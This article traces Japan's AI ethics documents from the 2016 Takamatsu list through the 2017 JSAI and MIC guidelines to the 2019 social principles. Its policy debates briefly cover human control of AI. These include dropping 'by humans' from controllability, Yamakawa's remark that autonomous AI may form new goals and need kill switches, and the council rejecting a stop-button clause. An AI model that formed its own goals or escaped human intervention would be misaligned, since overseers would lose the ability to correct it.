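# Japan's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the Japanese AI ethics documents before them

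## What did Japan's communications ministry propose for AI developers in 2016 and 2017?

In March 2019, the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the 2019 principles), seven principles for a society that uses artificial intelligence. An expert council drafted them under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy between ministries. Officials asked the council to build on existing work by other Japanese bodies. The earliest came from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose responsibilities include telecommunications and the internet.

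All of these texts are soft law: guidance that the state or an expert body publishes but that nobody has a legal duty to follow. They appeared in this order:

- **April 2016:** MIC distributes eight proposed principles for AI development at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu (the Takamatsu list).
- **February 2017:** The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, an association of researchers, releases nine articles of Ethical Guidelines (the JSAI guidelines).
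- **July 2017:** An expert group under MIC publishes the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions, with nine principles for developers (the 2017 draft guidelines).
- **May to December 2018:** A review council under the Cabinet Office drafts the social principles in eight sessions.
- **February 2019:** The government sets up the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI (the 2019 council) to finish the job.
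- **March 2019:** The government adopts the 2019 principles.
- **Later in 2019:** MIC issues companion guidelines for the people and companies that use AI.

The two sets of guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) eventually went into a single text for businesses, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), by MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Japan's AI strategies were developed separately. Ichikawa (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists MIC's 2016 and 2017 texts apart from the AI Technology Strategy of March 2017, and says Japan's strategies have put less weight on ethics and governance than other countries' have.

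### The Takamatsu meeting

The G7 ministers responsible for information and communications technology held their first meeting in 21 years on 29 and 30 April 2016, in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, the minister who headed MIC, chaired it. A few weeks earlier, The Japan Times had reported that she would bring a set of rules for AI research. The newspaper added that Google's AlphaGo had recently beaten a grandmaster at Go, and that the government expected AI to bring Japan about ¥121 trillion by 2045.

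MIC had prepared the proposal in a hurry. It had set up a study group only that February, according to the minutes of the review council's first session (Cabinet Office, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, 2018). The study group recommended international principles for AI research, modelled on the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

Takaichi handed out a single sheet, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which lists eight principles of one line each. Transparency means that people can explain and verify what a system does, and user assistance means that the system helps its users and gives them suitable choices. Controllability means control by humans. The next three are security, safety and privacy. Ethics means that developers respect human dignity and individual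 autonomy, and accountability means that they must answer to users and other stakeholders. A request to begin discussing an international guideline appears above the list.

MIC has since described the outcome as a success. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides from the ministry, reports that Takaichi asked the G7 to lead international discussions toward a non-regulatory, non-binding framework, and that the participating countries agreed. Takaichi was a little more careful at the time. The Japan Times reported that, after the first day, she told reporters her call for further discussion had met with general support.

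The declaration that the ministers signed (G7, 2016) contains neither the eight principles nor a promise to write a guideline. It mentions AI in one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data analytics, 5G and robotics. The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to research on such technologies and planned to take the "broader societal and economic implications" into account in their policies, without favoring any particular technology.

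The transcript of the closing press conference, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), helps to explain the gap. Takaichi called on the G7 to work with the OECD and others on AI development principles, but she also included research guidelines for AI in her list of what Japan itself would do after the meeting. None of the seven other heads of delegation mentioned AI in their opening remarks. Edward Vaizey, the British minister, discussed it only when a Kyodo News reporter asked him about the eight rules. He called the Japanese approach "very sensible" and said that Britain would like to help refine the principles. The ministers therefore seem to have supported discussing the principles while leaving the drafting to Japan.

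### Why connected AI seemed to need rules for developers

The list was based on an idea that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) calls AI networking. *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, the ministry's replies to public comments in the summer of 2017, defines this as AI systems coming to connect to the internet and other networks, and so forming networks with one another and with other kinds of system. Kentaro Katsuki, an MIC official, told the review council in 2018 that this mattered to the ministry because connection increases the benefits of AI and makes it more important to deal with the risks.

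Officials at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) set out their reasoning in an issues paper, *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* (13 December 2016). They argued that even an AI that does one narrow task has more uses once it works together with other AI systems. No matter who built it, once it is installed in a network it can also affect other systems, its users, people who never chose to use it, and society at large. The officials therefore wanted a guideline for all developers and for any AI that could be part of a network. They would have exempted only research inside closed spaces, such as a laboratory cut off from outside networks, partly out of regard for academic freedom and partly because the risk to outsiders is relatively low.

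In 2018, Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN told the review council that automated traders often set off sudden market crashes, which people do not understand well. He said the unpredictability comes from several AIs interacting, and that people will miss it if they discuss only one AI at a time.

This is a good reason to worry about networks, but it does not fully justify rules for developers, since much of the risk appears only when somebody combines systems and uses them. MIC's officials accepted this. They started with developers, but in the same issues paper they proposed a second, complementary guideline for users and for companies that provide AI services. They expected shared principles to help research go smoothly and make the public readier to accept AI networks. Because network services cross borders, they wanted other countries to share the principles too.

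MIC's papers also described the goal of this work, a "Wisdom Network Society". In it, people use AI networks to connect their wisdom, meaning their ability to deal with things using data and knowledge, and people rather than AI networks stay at the centre. MIC's papers thus used the term "human-centred" more than two years before it appeared in the title of the 2019 principles.

An expert group called the Conference toward AI Network Society did the drafting. MIC set it up in October 2016 under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Its members came from industry, universities and elsewhere in the private sector. Government agencies, national research institutes and industry groups sent observers.

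### The nine principles of 2017

The Conference consulted the public twice. The first round, on the list of issues, ran from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' (MIC's) *意見募集要領* (2016). An international symposium followed in March, and the second round, on a draft report with the guidelines attached, ran from 14 June to 7 July, according to MIC's *意見募集要領* (2017). MIC published the report on 28 July, according to its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The guidelines' title described them as a draft "for international discussions", and MIC took the text to the OECD and the G7, whose ministers referred to the Japanese work at Turin that September.

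According to Tsuchiya's summary, five "basic philosophies" precede the principles. The first is to aim for a human-centred society. The second is that stakeholders in different countries should share the guidelines as non-binding soft law, together with examples of good practice. The third is to balance benefits and risks properly. The fourth is that the guidelines should stay neutral between technologies and avoid burdening developers excessively. The fifth is that the guidelines should be continually reviewed and revised.

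The nine principles fall into three groups by purpose. The table shows the ministry's English summary of each principle next to the corresponding line from the Takamatsu sheet. Both are paraphrased, except for the verbs, which are unchanged.

| Principle | Purpose in 2017 | Takamatsu list, 2016 | 2017 draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Promote benefits | Absent | "Pay attention to" whether systems can connect and work together |
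| Transparency | Reduce risks | "Ensuring" that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | "Pay attention to" whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| Controllability | Reduce risks | "Ensuring" control by humans | "Pay attention to" controllability |
| Safety | Reduce risks | "Giving consideration" to the lives and bodies of users and third parties | "Take it into consideration" that systems will not harm life, body or property through actuators (moving parts) or other devices |
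| Security | Reduce risks | "Ensuring" robustness and dependability | "Pay attention to" security |
| Privacy | Reduce risks | "Giving consideration" to the privacy of users and third parties | Nearly the same |
| Ethics | Reduce risks | "Respecting" human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| User assistance | Win acceptance | "Giving consideration" to helping users and offering them choices | Nearly the same |
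| Accountability | Win acceptance | "Accomplishing" accountability to users and other stakeholders | "Make efforts to fulfill" it |

Collaboration is the one new principle. It follows directly from AI networking, because if the benefits come from connection, developers should build systems that can connect. Members of the Conference had asked for something like it in their first sessions. One member, Hirano, argued that future AI would consist of many systems combined in complicated ways, so the guidelines should address how they connect. Collaboration is also the only principle in the group for promoting benefits, while six of the nine principles are meant to reduce risks.

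The summary extends safety to cover property as well as people's lives and bodies, but it also links the harm to physical devices, which the Takamatsu sheet did not do.

Four of the eight original principles became weaker between April 2016 and July 2017. In the 2016 version, developers were to ensure transparency, controllability and security, and to accomplish accountability. In the 2017 version, they were to pay attention to the first three and make efforts at the fourth. The Japanese verb changed too, from *kakuho suru* (to secure) to *ryūi suru* (to bear in mind), so the difference does not come from translation. Developers were only ever asked to consider safety, privacy and user assistance. The ethics principle used the verb "respect" in both years.

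The transparency principle also became narrower. In deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, a program learns from examples, and the issues paper of December 2016 noted that people find it hard to follow how the program reaches a judgment. For AI with serious consequences, the paper suggested a firm duty to make inputs, outputs and communications verifiable, but only a duty to try to do the same for judgments, as far as technology and cost allow. At about the same time, the phrase "by humans" was dropped from the controllability principle. The paper envisaged supervision by people "or other trustworthy AI", which could stop a system, disconnect it or repair it.

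### The objections and the ministry's answers

At the end of 2016, officials at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) were still considering how to get developers to follow the principles. They thought legislation premature while AI was in its infancy, at least until harm became markedly more likely. But the MIC paper suggested that governments might include the principles in the conditions for public purchases and research grants. It also suggested that an independent body could certify AI that met the principles, using information that developers volunteered, and that users who had relied on a certificate could face less liability if the AI harmed someone.

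The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dropped certification from its proposals after the first consultation. One commenter had objected that it would discourage free development and hold AI back. In *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, which summarises the comments without naming the people who sent them, the ministry explained that it deleted the item so that nobody would think the state meant to create a compulsory scheme.

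The same replies explain the softer verbs. One critic doubted that anyone could be sure of stopping an AI safely, and proposed replacing the principle of control with one about which risks society can tolerate. The ministry kept the principle but made it less demanding. Officials wrote that the principles are not standards developers must meet. Developers should attend to controllability as far as their technology allows, then account for what they did, including the limits of their control. This position is honest, and it relies mostly on accountability. It also means that a developer who has little control over a system, and admits it, still complies.

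Other critics worried that the duties would burden people who write AI software, since software alone cannot guarantee safety or control. The ministry agreed and applied the duties to whole systems instead. It had also planned to leave "AI" undefined because researchers disagree about the term, but critics warned that a vague scope would discourage people from developing software. The ministry then defined AI as software that changes its own outputs or programs during use, for example by learning from data, and systems that contain such software.

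The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications barely changed the scope of its guidelines. In the second consultation, a critic wanted to leave out general-purpose AI, which could handle many kinds of task where existing systems handled one, arguing that it lay far in the future and that rules for it could restrict research. Officials refused because experts disagreed about when such AI would arrive, the line between specialised and general AI was hard to draw, and influential efforts in Japan and abroad covered both. They added only a sentence about continuing to discuss the definition. They also rejected a request to exempt researchers, because AI research and development often happen together, but the guidelines still excluded secure test environments closed off from the outside.

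Some comments asked for stricter rules. One person wanted the guidelines to keep AI a mere tool, forbid arming it and forbid it to copy itself. The ministry pointed to its existing principles on ethics and controllability and added no prohibition.

When Katsuki presented the draft to the review council in May 2018, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a robotics researcher at the University of Tokyo, said that explaining an AI's behaviour, verifying its inputs and outputs and keeping it controllable were much harder than the list suggested, and were not possible with current technology. He did not object to the aims, but thought these problems would hold back the spread of AI unless somebody solved them.

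Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, raised a different objection on behalf of Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation. In the Cabinet Office minutes, he compared Japan's position in AI to losing an away match by about five goals to nil. He argued that ethical guidelines and development principles would be pointless if Japanese companies ended up on American or Chinese platforms and had to do things the owners' way. He was objecting to setting out principles before Japan could compete, not to the content of the nine principles. That was a fair objection to a ministry that hoped to influence the rest of the world by writing principles.

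The deep learning company Preferred Networks addressed MIC's central idea more directly. Its *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018) asked the council to specify which information systems it meant by "AI", because the whole discussion depends on the answer. Yusuke Doi, who attended for the company, asked whether some of the problems that people blame on AI, such as Facebook's suspected influence on the American presidential election, actually come from information systems now being connected. If he was right, part of what MIC called the risk of AI networking was a risk of networking, and principles for AI developers would not address it.

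The choice of soft law did not settle the worry about discouraging companies. In 2018 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) defended soft law again, this time for its principles on using AI. It argued that binding rules could stunt a young technology, so consensus and shared good practice were better. It was answering a commenter who had argued that improvised soft law makes investors nervous and that a government wanting to regulate AI should pass a proper law with precise definitions. In *AI ガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見* (2019), Keidanren acknowledged that MIC's guidelines for users were not binding but still feared that their influence would make companies hold back.

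Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, had warned the review council of the opposite danger. He said that when something goes wrong in an area without rules, governments tend to impose strict ones all at once, as he thought had happened with drones in Japan, and people then work for years to loosen them. He recommended passing light legislation before problems occurred.

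## What did Japan's AI researchers ask of themselves in 2017?

Japan's AI researchers were writing rules for themselves while the communications ministry was consulting the public about principles for AI developers. Their professional association, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, released the JSAI guidelines on 28 February 2017, five months before the ministry published its nine principles. The first eight of the guidelines' nine articles describe how the society's members should behave, while Article 9, the most debated, covers how AI itself should behave.

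### From a magazine cover to a code of conduct

Wright's 2023 article *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* traces the guidelines to a scandal. The society had held a competition for members to design the cover of its journal. The winning picture showed a humanoid maid in the form of a young woman, holding a broom and a book. Many people called it sexist, and critics on social media pointed out that men dominated the society and its leadership. Arisa Ema, a member who studies science and technology in society, persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee in 2014.

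Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the committee, gave a more general reason at a public meeting in May 2017, saying that the society had created the committee because AI was attracting more attention. Both accounts can be true. At the same meeting, the moderators read out a comment that described the cover as the committee's starting point and asked for a clearer position on freedom of expression, according to the society's Japanese record (人工知能学会, 2017).

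The committee's nine members included a science fiction writer, a science journalist and a consultant as well as academics. They could not agree on what the ethics of AI was, or even on what AI was, so they decided to begin with the ethics of researchers. In slides from June 2016, Matsuo also warned that, in the middle of an AI boom, somebody outside the field might rush out "three principles of AI" first, for political or marketing purposes. Japan had distributed the Takamatsu list about five weeks earlier, though Matsuo did not mention it.

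The committee presented a draft of ten articles at the society's annual conference on 6 June 2016. Shun Tutiya, a professor on the panel, argued that AI researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they had to society. In his slides, he compared a code to the Hippocratic oath and suggested that researchers needed to declare that they were not a cult. He sorted the draft into the duties of any citizen, such as obeying the law and respecting privacy, and the duties of an expert, such as honesty about one's work. The committee seems to have followed this division, since Articles 2 to 4 of the final text cover the citizen's duties and Articles 5 to 8 cover the expert's.

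After collecting comments online and from ethics specialists, the committee revised the draft in December. According to the society's timeline, the board received the draft on 23 January 2017 and approved it on 28 February. Matsuo later said the board had rejected it once before that.

### The duties of members

Several of the articles would suit almost any profession. Members are to contribute to peace, safety and welfare and protect basic rights (Article 1), respect laws and contracts (Article 2), respect privacy (Article 3) and act fairly (Article 4). Under Article 8, they are to keep improving their abilities, explain AI to the public and learn from the public. The June 2016 draft was more condescending on this last point. Researchers were to "enlighten" society and correct its mistaken beliefs about AI.

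Article 5 covers safety and control, which had no article of their own in the draft. Members explicitly acknowledge that they are responsible for the safety and control of AI. They pay attention to safety, controllability and necessary confidentiality, and they try to give users proper information and warnings. The Japanese verb for "pay attention to" is *ryūi suru*, which the ministry also chose for its principle of controllability that July, so neither text forbids building a system that its builders cannot fully control.

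Article 6, on honesty, commits members to making no false or unclear claims and to explaining the technical limits and problems of the AI they have developed. A researcher who kept quiet about a known weakness would fall short of this, even without exaggerating. Disclosing weaknesses could put a researcher at a disadvantage during a boom, when investors and journalists want to hear about successes.

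Article 7 could put researchers at more risk, because following it might mean speaking out against an employer or a funder. Members must examine the results of the AI they have developed and warn the public of potential dangers. They also recognise that other people may use their work to do harm, and they try to prevent it. Nobody should suffer for discovering or reporting misuse. But the guidelines don't specify how serious a danger has to be, whom to tell, or what the society would do if a company punished the person who spoke out. The draft was more specific about misuse. Researchers who discovered it were to demand an explanation from the person responsible and, if the answer was not good enough, take steps to stop it.

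The guidelines do not mention weapons, although Article 2 forbids using AI with the intention of harming others, even indirectly. Commenters at the May 2017 meeting pointed out the omission. Koichi Hori, a committee member, replied that he would never do military research himself, but that any technology could have military uses, even a program that plays shogi (Japanese chess). He thought researchers should give people accurate information and use all their imagination to foresee and prevent misuse.

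Wright's main complaint is that the final text does not mention sexism or gender discrimination, even though the committee was set up because of a row about sexism. The omission looks worse because the draft told researchers not to discriminate by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability, and the committee removed that list. The general duty of fairness in Article 4 still covers women, but it concerns the development and use of AI, so it would hardly have applied to the choice of a magazine cover.

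### How much force the guidelines have

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) asked more of its members in English than in Japanese. *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, the English version, states that members "shall undertake and comply with" the guidelines. In the Japanese original, members only try to act with the guidelines in mind. The articles differ in the same way, as this comparison of paraphrased duties shows.

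| Subject | Draft, June 2016 | Japanese text, February 2017 | English version, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text as a whole | Researchers swear to comply | Members try to act by it | Members "shall" comply |
| Threats to human safety (Article 1) | Must remove them | Try to remove them | "Need to" remove them |
| Discrimination (Article 4) | Do not discriminate, on six named grounds or others | Take care not to discriminate in development | "Will not be biased" in development |
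| Limits of one's own AI (Article 6) | Have a duty to explain them | Explain them | "Are obliged to" explain them |
| Potential dangers (Article 7) | Must warn society | Must warn society | "Must" warn society |
| People who report misuse (Article 7) | Must not suffer for it | Try to ensure that they do not suffer | "Shall" suffer no loss |

Hideaki Takeda, another committee member, explained at the May meeting that "should" had become "endeavour to" during the board's discussions so that the articles would not create obligations. The English version restored much of the draft's firmness, so foreign readers could easily think that Japanese researchers had promised more than they had. Only the duty to warn society stayed firm in all three texts.

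In a statement published with the guidelines, Matsuo (2017) wrote that there was no pressing plan for a system to check papers or research projects against them. The committee would consider one if most members and the public wanted it. He described the guidelines as "expressing what is obvious", that the society does research for the benefit of the public, and hoped that saying so would give researchers and the public a basis for talking to each other. He also quoted Tutiya, with approval, as saying that people worry about what AI researchers will do, so it helps to tell them that the researchers are not mad scientists.

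Wright sees this as public relations. He argues that the society treated a legitimate complaint about its members' attitudes as a public misunderstanding, and reassured members that nothing in their work would have to change. The second claim is hard to dispute, since when somebody asked in May whether the guidelines restricted research, Matsuo answered that of course they did not. But Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University distinguished institutional constraints from constraints in a person's mind, and said that guidelines with no constraint at all would not be quite right either. He thought researchers should not work only for papers and business.

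At the meeting, Danit Gal, who represented an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE, asked the engineers whether they should build a technology just because they could. Satoshi Kurihara said that engineers could not refuse to build it, but had to build it properly. Hiromitsu Hattori and Takeda also said that they would build what was technically possible. Takeda added that nobody really knows whether an invention will make things better. He suggested that the next generation of AI research might need a real constraint, beyond the one in the mind, in which researchers would list the possible harms of a new technology and have somebody evaluate them. The 2017 guidelines contain no such procedure for carrying out the duty in Article 7.

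### Article 9 and the machine as a member of society

Under Article 9, AI must follow the guidelines in the same way as the society's members in order to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". In the Japanese version, the AI must be *able* to follow them as well as members do. Both versions set a condition for admission, so neither applies to a program that nobody wants to admit. Matsuo told the May meeting that he was not thinking of any existing technology.

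His statement gives several reasons for the article. One is what he called reflexivity, meaning that the rules also apply to whatever people make while following them. He compared this to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In May he added that if an AI that followed the guidelines built another AI, that one would have to follow them too. Another reason is Japanese culture. Cartoons about friendly robots, such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, had inspired AI researchers, and he thought that many Japanese people could easily imagine AI as a member of society. Finally, he wanted to start a debate, at a time when people in the EU were discussing legal personhood for robots. He expected readers to wonder whether a machine could follow the guidelines at all, and hoped that they would then ask what ethics is.

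Some of the members' duties carry over to an AI well enough. Engineers can try to build a system that protects personal data, and can test whether it makes false claims or conceals its limits. The duty to warn society about AI that one has developed makes sense only for an AI that develops AI, which is the case Matsuo had in mind. Article 8 is harder to apply. It commits members to continually trying to improve their own abilities, and a machine that did the same would keep becoming more capable, which could make it harder for people to keep it under control, the aim of Article 5. The standard is also vague. Members only have to try, and nobody checks whether they do, so it is unclear what would count as failure for a machine.

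Gal liked the idea of holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, and called it revolutionary, but she doubted that Article 9 could work. She said people do not understand human intelligence well enough to copy it. She also saw a double standard, because the article requires human responsibility from machines that cannot yet bear any. To be a member of society, she argued, AI needs duties and responsibilities, and she asked how anyone could hold it responsible for decisions that come from data and algorithms that people made.

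The committee members gave her rather different answers:

- **Nishida**, who had pushed for the article, had a practical reason. AI would soon make decisions about life and property, in self-driving cars and financial trading, while law and custom had developed for dealings between humans. He thought it useful to give AI a social position, perhaps like the legal personality of a company.
- **Hase**, the science fiction writer, said that nobody could yet define a standard more ethical than the human one. If AI became more ethical than people, the society might have to rewrite the article. He also thought that an AI that could not communicate and account for itself could hardly become a member of society.
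- **Hori** said that the committee took no view on whether AI was equal, superior or inferior to humans. Society as a whole should decide that.

Nishida's problem is real, but Article 9 does little to solve it. When a self-driving car kills someone, the victim's family needs to know which person or company is liable, and treating the car as a quasi-member of society could make that less clear. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a panellist who led a non-profit group working on general-purpose AI, came closer to finding a technical use for the article. He argued that a highly autonomous AI will form new goals as it interacts with its surroundings, even if people designed its original one. Developers would need kill switches at several levels and ways to detect dangerous goals and, ideally, prevent them from forming. He said this leads back to Article 9's question of how to give AI something like human ethics.

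Wright argues that all this science fiction moves the ethical problems into the future, which lets researchers overlook present ones such as gender discrimination. This criticism is too broad for the whole text, since the other eight articles are about what researchers do now, but it fits parts of the discussion better. Near the end of the panel in May, for example, Gal asked whether people should give an AI partner freedom of expression, and Nishida thought they should.

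### How the guidelines differ from the ministry's

Ema opened the May meeting by dividing the field into three, a scheme that she adapted from the ethics of neuroscience. JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017) gives her definitions:

- **Research ethics** is about the social responsibility and misconduct of researchers, and applies to every science.
- **AI ethics** is about the principles and governance of AI development, and about the effects of AI on law, the economy and society.
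- **Ethical AI** means AI that itself behaves morally.

She placed the JSAI guidelines mostly under research ethics, with Article 9 under ethical AI. The ministry's work belongs to AI ethics, because it deals with how people should develop AI and how AI affects its users. She added that discussions beyond research ethics also need non-engineers, including lawyers, economists and policymakers. Some commenters at the meeting also wanted the society to bring in experts on law and ethics.

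Suppose a researcher builds a system whose judgments nobody can explain. Under the ministry's principle of transparency, the developer should pay attention to whether people can explain what the system does. Article 6 instead concerns the researcher's conduct, so the researcher may build the system but has to be frank that nobody can explain it. The ministry's principles also cover any developer of AI that can connect to a network, whereas the society's guidelines don't apply to a programmer who never joined it.

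Wright reports that the ministry's expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, drew on the society's ethics committee to help set its agenda and involved several of the same people. The conference did not adopt the idea that AI itself should follow the rules.

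## How did the government's 2018 council use the earlier documents?

In 2018 the Cabinet Office brought the work of the ministry and the research society together in the review council. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of its first session, on 8 May, the council was to write principles for a human-centred AI society, taking full account of the 2017 draft guidelines, the JSAI guidelines, and principles for using AI that Keidanren, the business federation, was still discussing. The government wanted to present the result to the G7 and the OECD, and Japan was due to host the G20 in 2019.

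Many of the same people were also involved. Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, also chaired the review council. Yutaka Matsuo, the head of the research society's ethics committee, was a member, as were Arisa Ema, Koichi Hori and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who had all spoken at the society's public meeting in May 2017. Hiroaki Kitano, who led Keidanren's task force on AI, was vice-chair. The council could therefore draw on all three texts without going through them article by article, and it seems to have done so. The JSAI guidelines do not appear by name in the minutes of the November, December or February meetings, but Hori and Ema wrote parts of the draft.

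### The first session

At the two-hour first session, officials and members gave five presentations. These covered the three texts, along with an economy ministry guide to contracts for AI and data and a report by the Cabinet Office's own advisory board on AI and human society.

The advisory board had met six times between May 2016 and January 2017. Its report dealt more with society at large than with developers. It raised the possibility that AI could manipulate people's feelings, beliefs and behaviour without their knowledge, or rank and sort them. It also covered liability for accidents, rights in works that AI creates, education, changes in jobs, and a divide between people who can and cannot use AI. The terms of reference did not list this report, but the council's later drafts cover many of the same topics, including warnings about manipulation and a principle on education.

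Takao Nitta, who spoke for the secretariat, traced the phrase "human-centric AI" to the G7 ministers' declaration at Turin in September 2017. The ministers had said they shared a vision of human-centric AI and agreed to develop it further. Officials at the communications ministry had been writing about a human-centred society since 2016, so the G7 mainly added authority to the idea. Kazuto Ataka, the chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, wanted to drop the phrase. He argued that humans make everything artificial, so AI is human-centred by definition. Sudoh kept the phrase because it was familiar in Europe and America.

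Keidanren contributed the term "AI-Ready". Kitano said that companies and societies gain little from new technology unless they reorganise themselves, so Japan had to become ready for AI. Keidanren published its strategy only on 19 February 2019, when the council's draft was nearly finished, so the idea must have reached the draft mostly through Kitano and other people who sat on both bodies. According to the minutes of the February meeting, the strategy includes a five-level scale for companies, from those that leave their systems entirely to suppliers to those where everybody understands data and AI.

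Several members thought principles would achieve little if Japan lost to American and Chinese companies. Matsuo told the council that nothing would matter unless Japan won in industry. Kitano added that Google and Amazon never mentioned the OECD in their discussions with him. He said the two companies made their own rules and worried only about their Chinese rivals.

Hori objected that Japan was going to propose the principles to other countries, so he saw little need for the council to talk about winning and losing, and preferred to ask what would be good for humanity. He also thought that more than one kind of society was desirable, and that discussing several might show Japan a way to succeed that differed from Google's. Takehiro Ohya, the legal philosopher, answered that the council had to reconcile the two concerns. Nobody abroad would listen, he said, if Japan proposed principles because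 they helped Japanese industry, so Japan needed fine words that also favoured it as far as possible.

The council more or less followed Ohya's advice. Its draft included a principle of fair competition, under which no country or company should use a concentration of AI resources to collect data unfairly or infringe another country's sovereignty. In November, Hori welcomed the words about sovereignty as a discreet message to China.

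### Why the principles for developers disappeared

By the seventh session, on 6 November, the secretariat had divided the principles into two parts, as Kitano had suggested. The social principles were for society, especially legislators and government bodies. The other part was for people who develop AI or build businesses on it.

The minutes of that session show that members wanted to spend little time on developers. Susumu Hirano, a specialist in product liability at Chuo University, said the communications ministry's conference had discussed the subject many times over a year or two. The council lacked the time to go as deep, so he suggested that it refer to existing work and concentrate on the social principles, which were new. Kitano agreed, saying that so many bodies had written principles for developers that people already had a fair idea of what belonged in them. The 2017 draft guidelines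 thus gave the council a reason not to repeat that work.

Officials wanted to keep the developers' part open for another month. That morning a newspaper had reported that European experts were proposing strict rules, apparently including compulsory liability insurance, and the EU planned to publish its own draft in December. Members also had not settled how the two parts should relate. Hirano wanted the developers' principles to come under the social ones. Kitano explained that the government would then have to encourage developers to adopt them, whereas two parallel lists would leave that choice to the developers.

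In the next version, described in the minutes of the eighth session on 13 December, developers were to write their own principles, based on the social principles, and comply with them. The draft called for a non-regulatory, non-binding framework that countries would share, and it gave six principles as examples. Kitano remarked that the social principles already contained nearly all the ideas in the developers' principles. He thought it might be better simply to ask developers to write specific principles that fitted the framework.

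The adopted text does not include the six examples. The December and February minutes do not record a decision to remove them, but Kitano's remark is the most likely explanation. After the December session, he, Sudoh and the secretariat were to revise the draft and email it to members, so they could have cut the examples without public discussion.

Kitano's reasoning works well for privacy and security, which appear in both kinds of list, but less well for controllability, because the council's view of human control differed from the ministry's.

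### Whether a person must decide

Under the November draft, people were to judge an AI's proposals for themselves. Kitano saw a dilemma in this, because passengers in a self-driving car hand over life-and-death decisions and would be in more danger if a person had to approve every turn. People adopt AI largely because it judges better than they do, he said, so insisting on a human decision for the sake of dignity could mean accepting avoidable harm. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan said that his company already let software decide some simple contracts and claims because it had become more accurate than people, and that staff checked the algorithm but no longer checked each case.

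Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN suggested that AI might need some rights and responsibilities. His suggestion resembles the hope behind Article 9 of the JSAI guidelines that AI could become a quasi-member of society, but nobody mentioned the article. In May, Yasuo Kuniyoshi had called Article 9 an extremely demanding requirement that JSAI had slipped in at the end.

Ohya said that lawmakers could give AI legal personality, as they do for companies, but that this would be meaningless unless the AI also had assets to pay for the damage it caused. Without legal personality for AI, people would remain responsible, because somebody chose to use the system and somebody chose to offer it to the public. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks favoured keeping people responsible. He proposed that people should decide about the *use* of AI rather than about each of its proposals, and the December draft followed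 his approach.

The question came up again in February 2019, when JEITA, the electronics industry's association, asked that people be able to step in and curb excessive automation. Officials noted that the EU's draft had a similar idea, such as a stop button, and proposed a clause about designing systems so that people could intervene. The members rejected it. Kitano argued that where an AI was reliably better than people, human intervention would lower quality and could lead to deaths. Hori mentioned research on avoiding collisions between aircraft, in which AI usually did better than people. Nakagawa thought that Europeans still believed they could fully control AI as a tool, while the Japanese approach was to work with it.

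This differed greatly from the 2016 Takamatsu list, which called for human control. The members' examples show that constant human approval can be a bad idea, but not that people can do without a way to step in. Simple insurance claims and collision avoidance are narrow tasks where people can measure a system's accuracy, whereas a stop button is most useful for systems whose reliability nobody has established.

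### What counts as AI

Preferred Networks had asked the council in May to specify which systems it meant by "AI". Matsuo agreed that the question mattered, because anyone could escape rules about AI by arguing over what the word means. He said the council could not really avoid saying whether Google is AI.

The drafters interpreted AI very broadly, as highly complex information systems in general rather than a particular technology. In December, Kitano explained that AI has no clear definition and usually works as one part of a larger system, so a narrow definition would lead to fruitless arguments about what counts as AI.

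In 2017, the communications ministry had instead limited AI to software that changes itself during use and systems containing such software. Nakagawa recalled in February that the council had also started by limiting AI to systems that change themselves by learning from data, until Maruyama objected that this left out too much. In December, Maruyama had warned against tying the principles closely to data, citing AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi without records of human games.

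Many of the people and companies that commented on the draft in 2019 found the definition too broad. Urakawa suggested borrowing from the EU experts' definition, which refers to systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and taking action. Kitano was open to that or to explaining the existing wording more fully, but he expected that nearly all advanced systems would include AI in future, which would make the two definitions nearly equivalent.

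One clear advantage of the broad version is that the principles still apply if a problem comes from connected information systems rather than from AI, as Preferred Networks suspected of some cases. This breadth is workable mainly because the principles are soft law. A binding law with the same scope would cover a large part of the computer industry.

### The fear of binding duties

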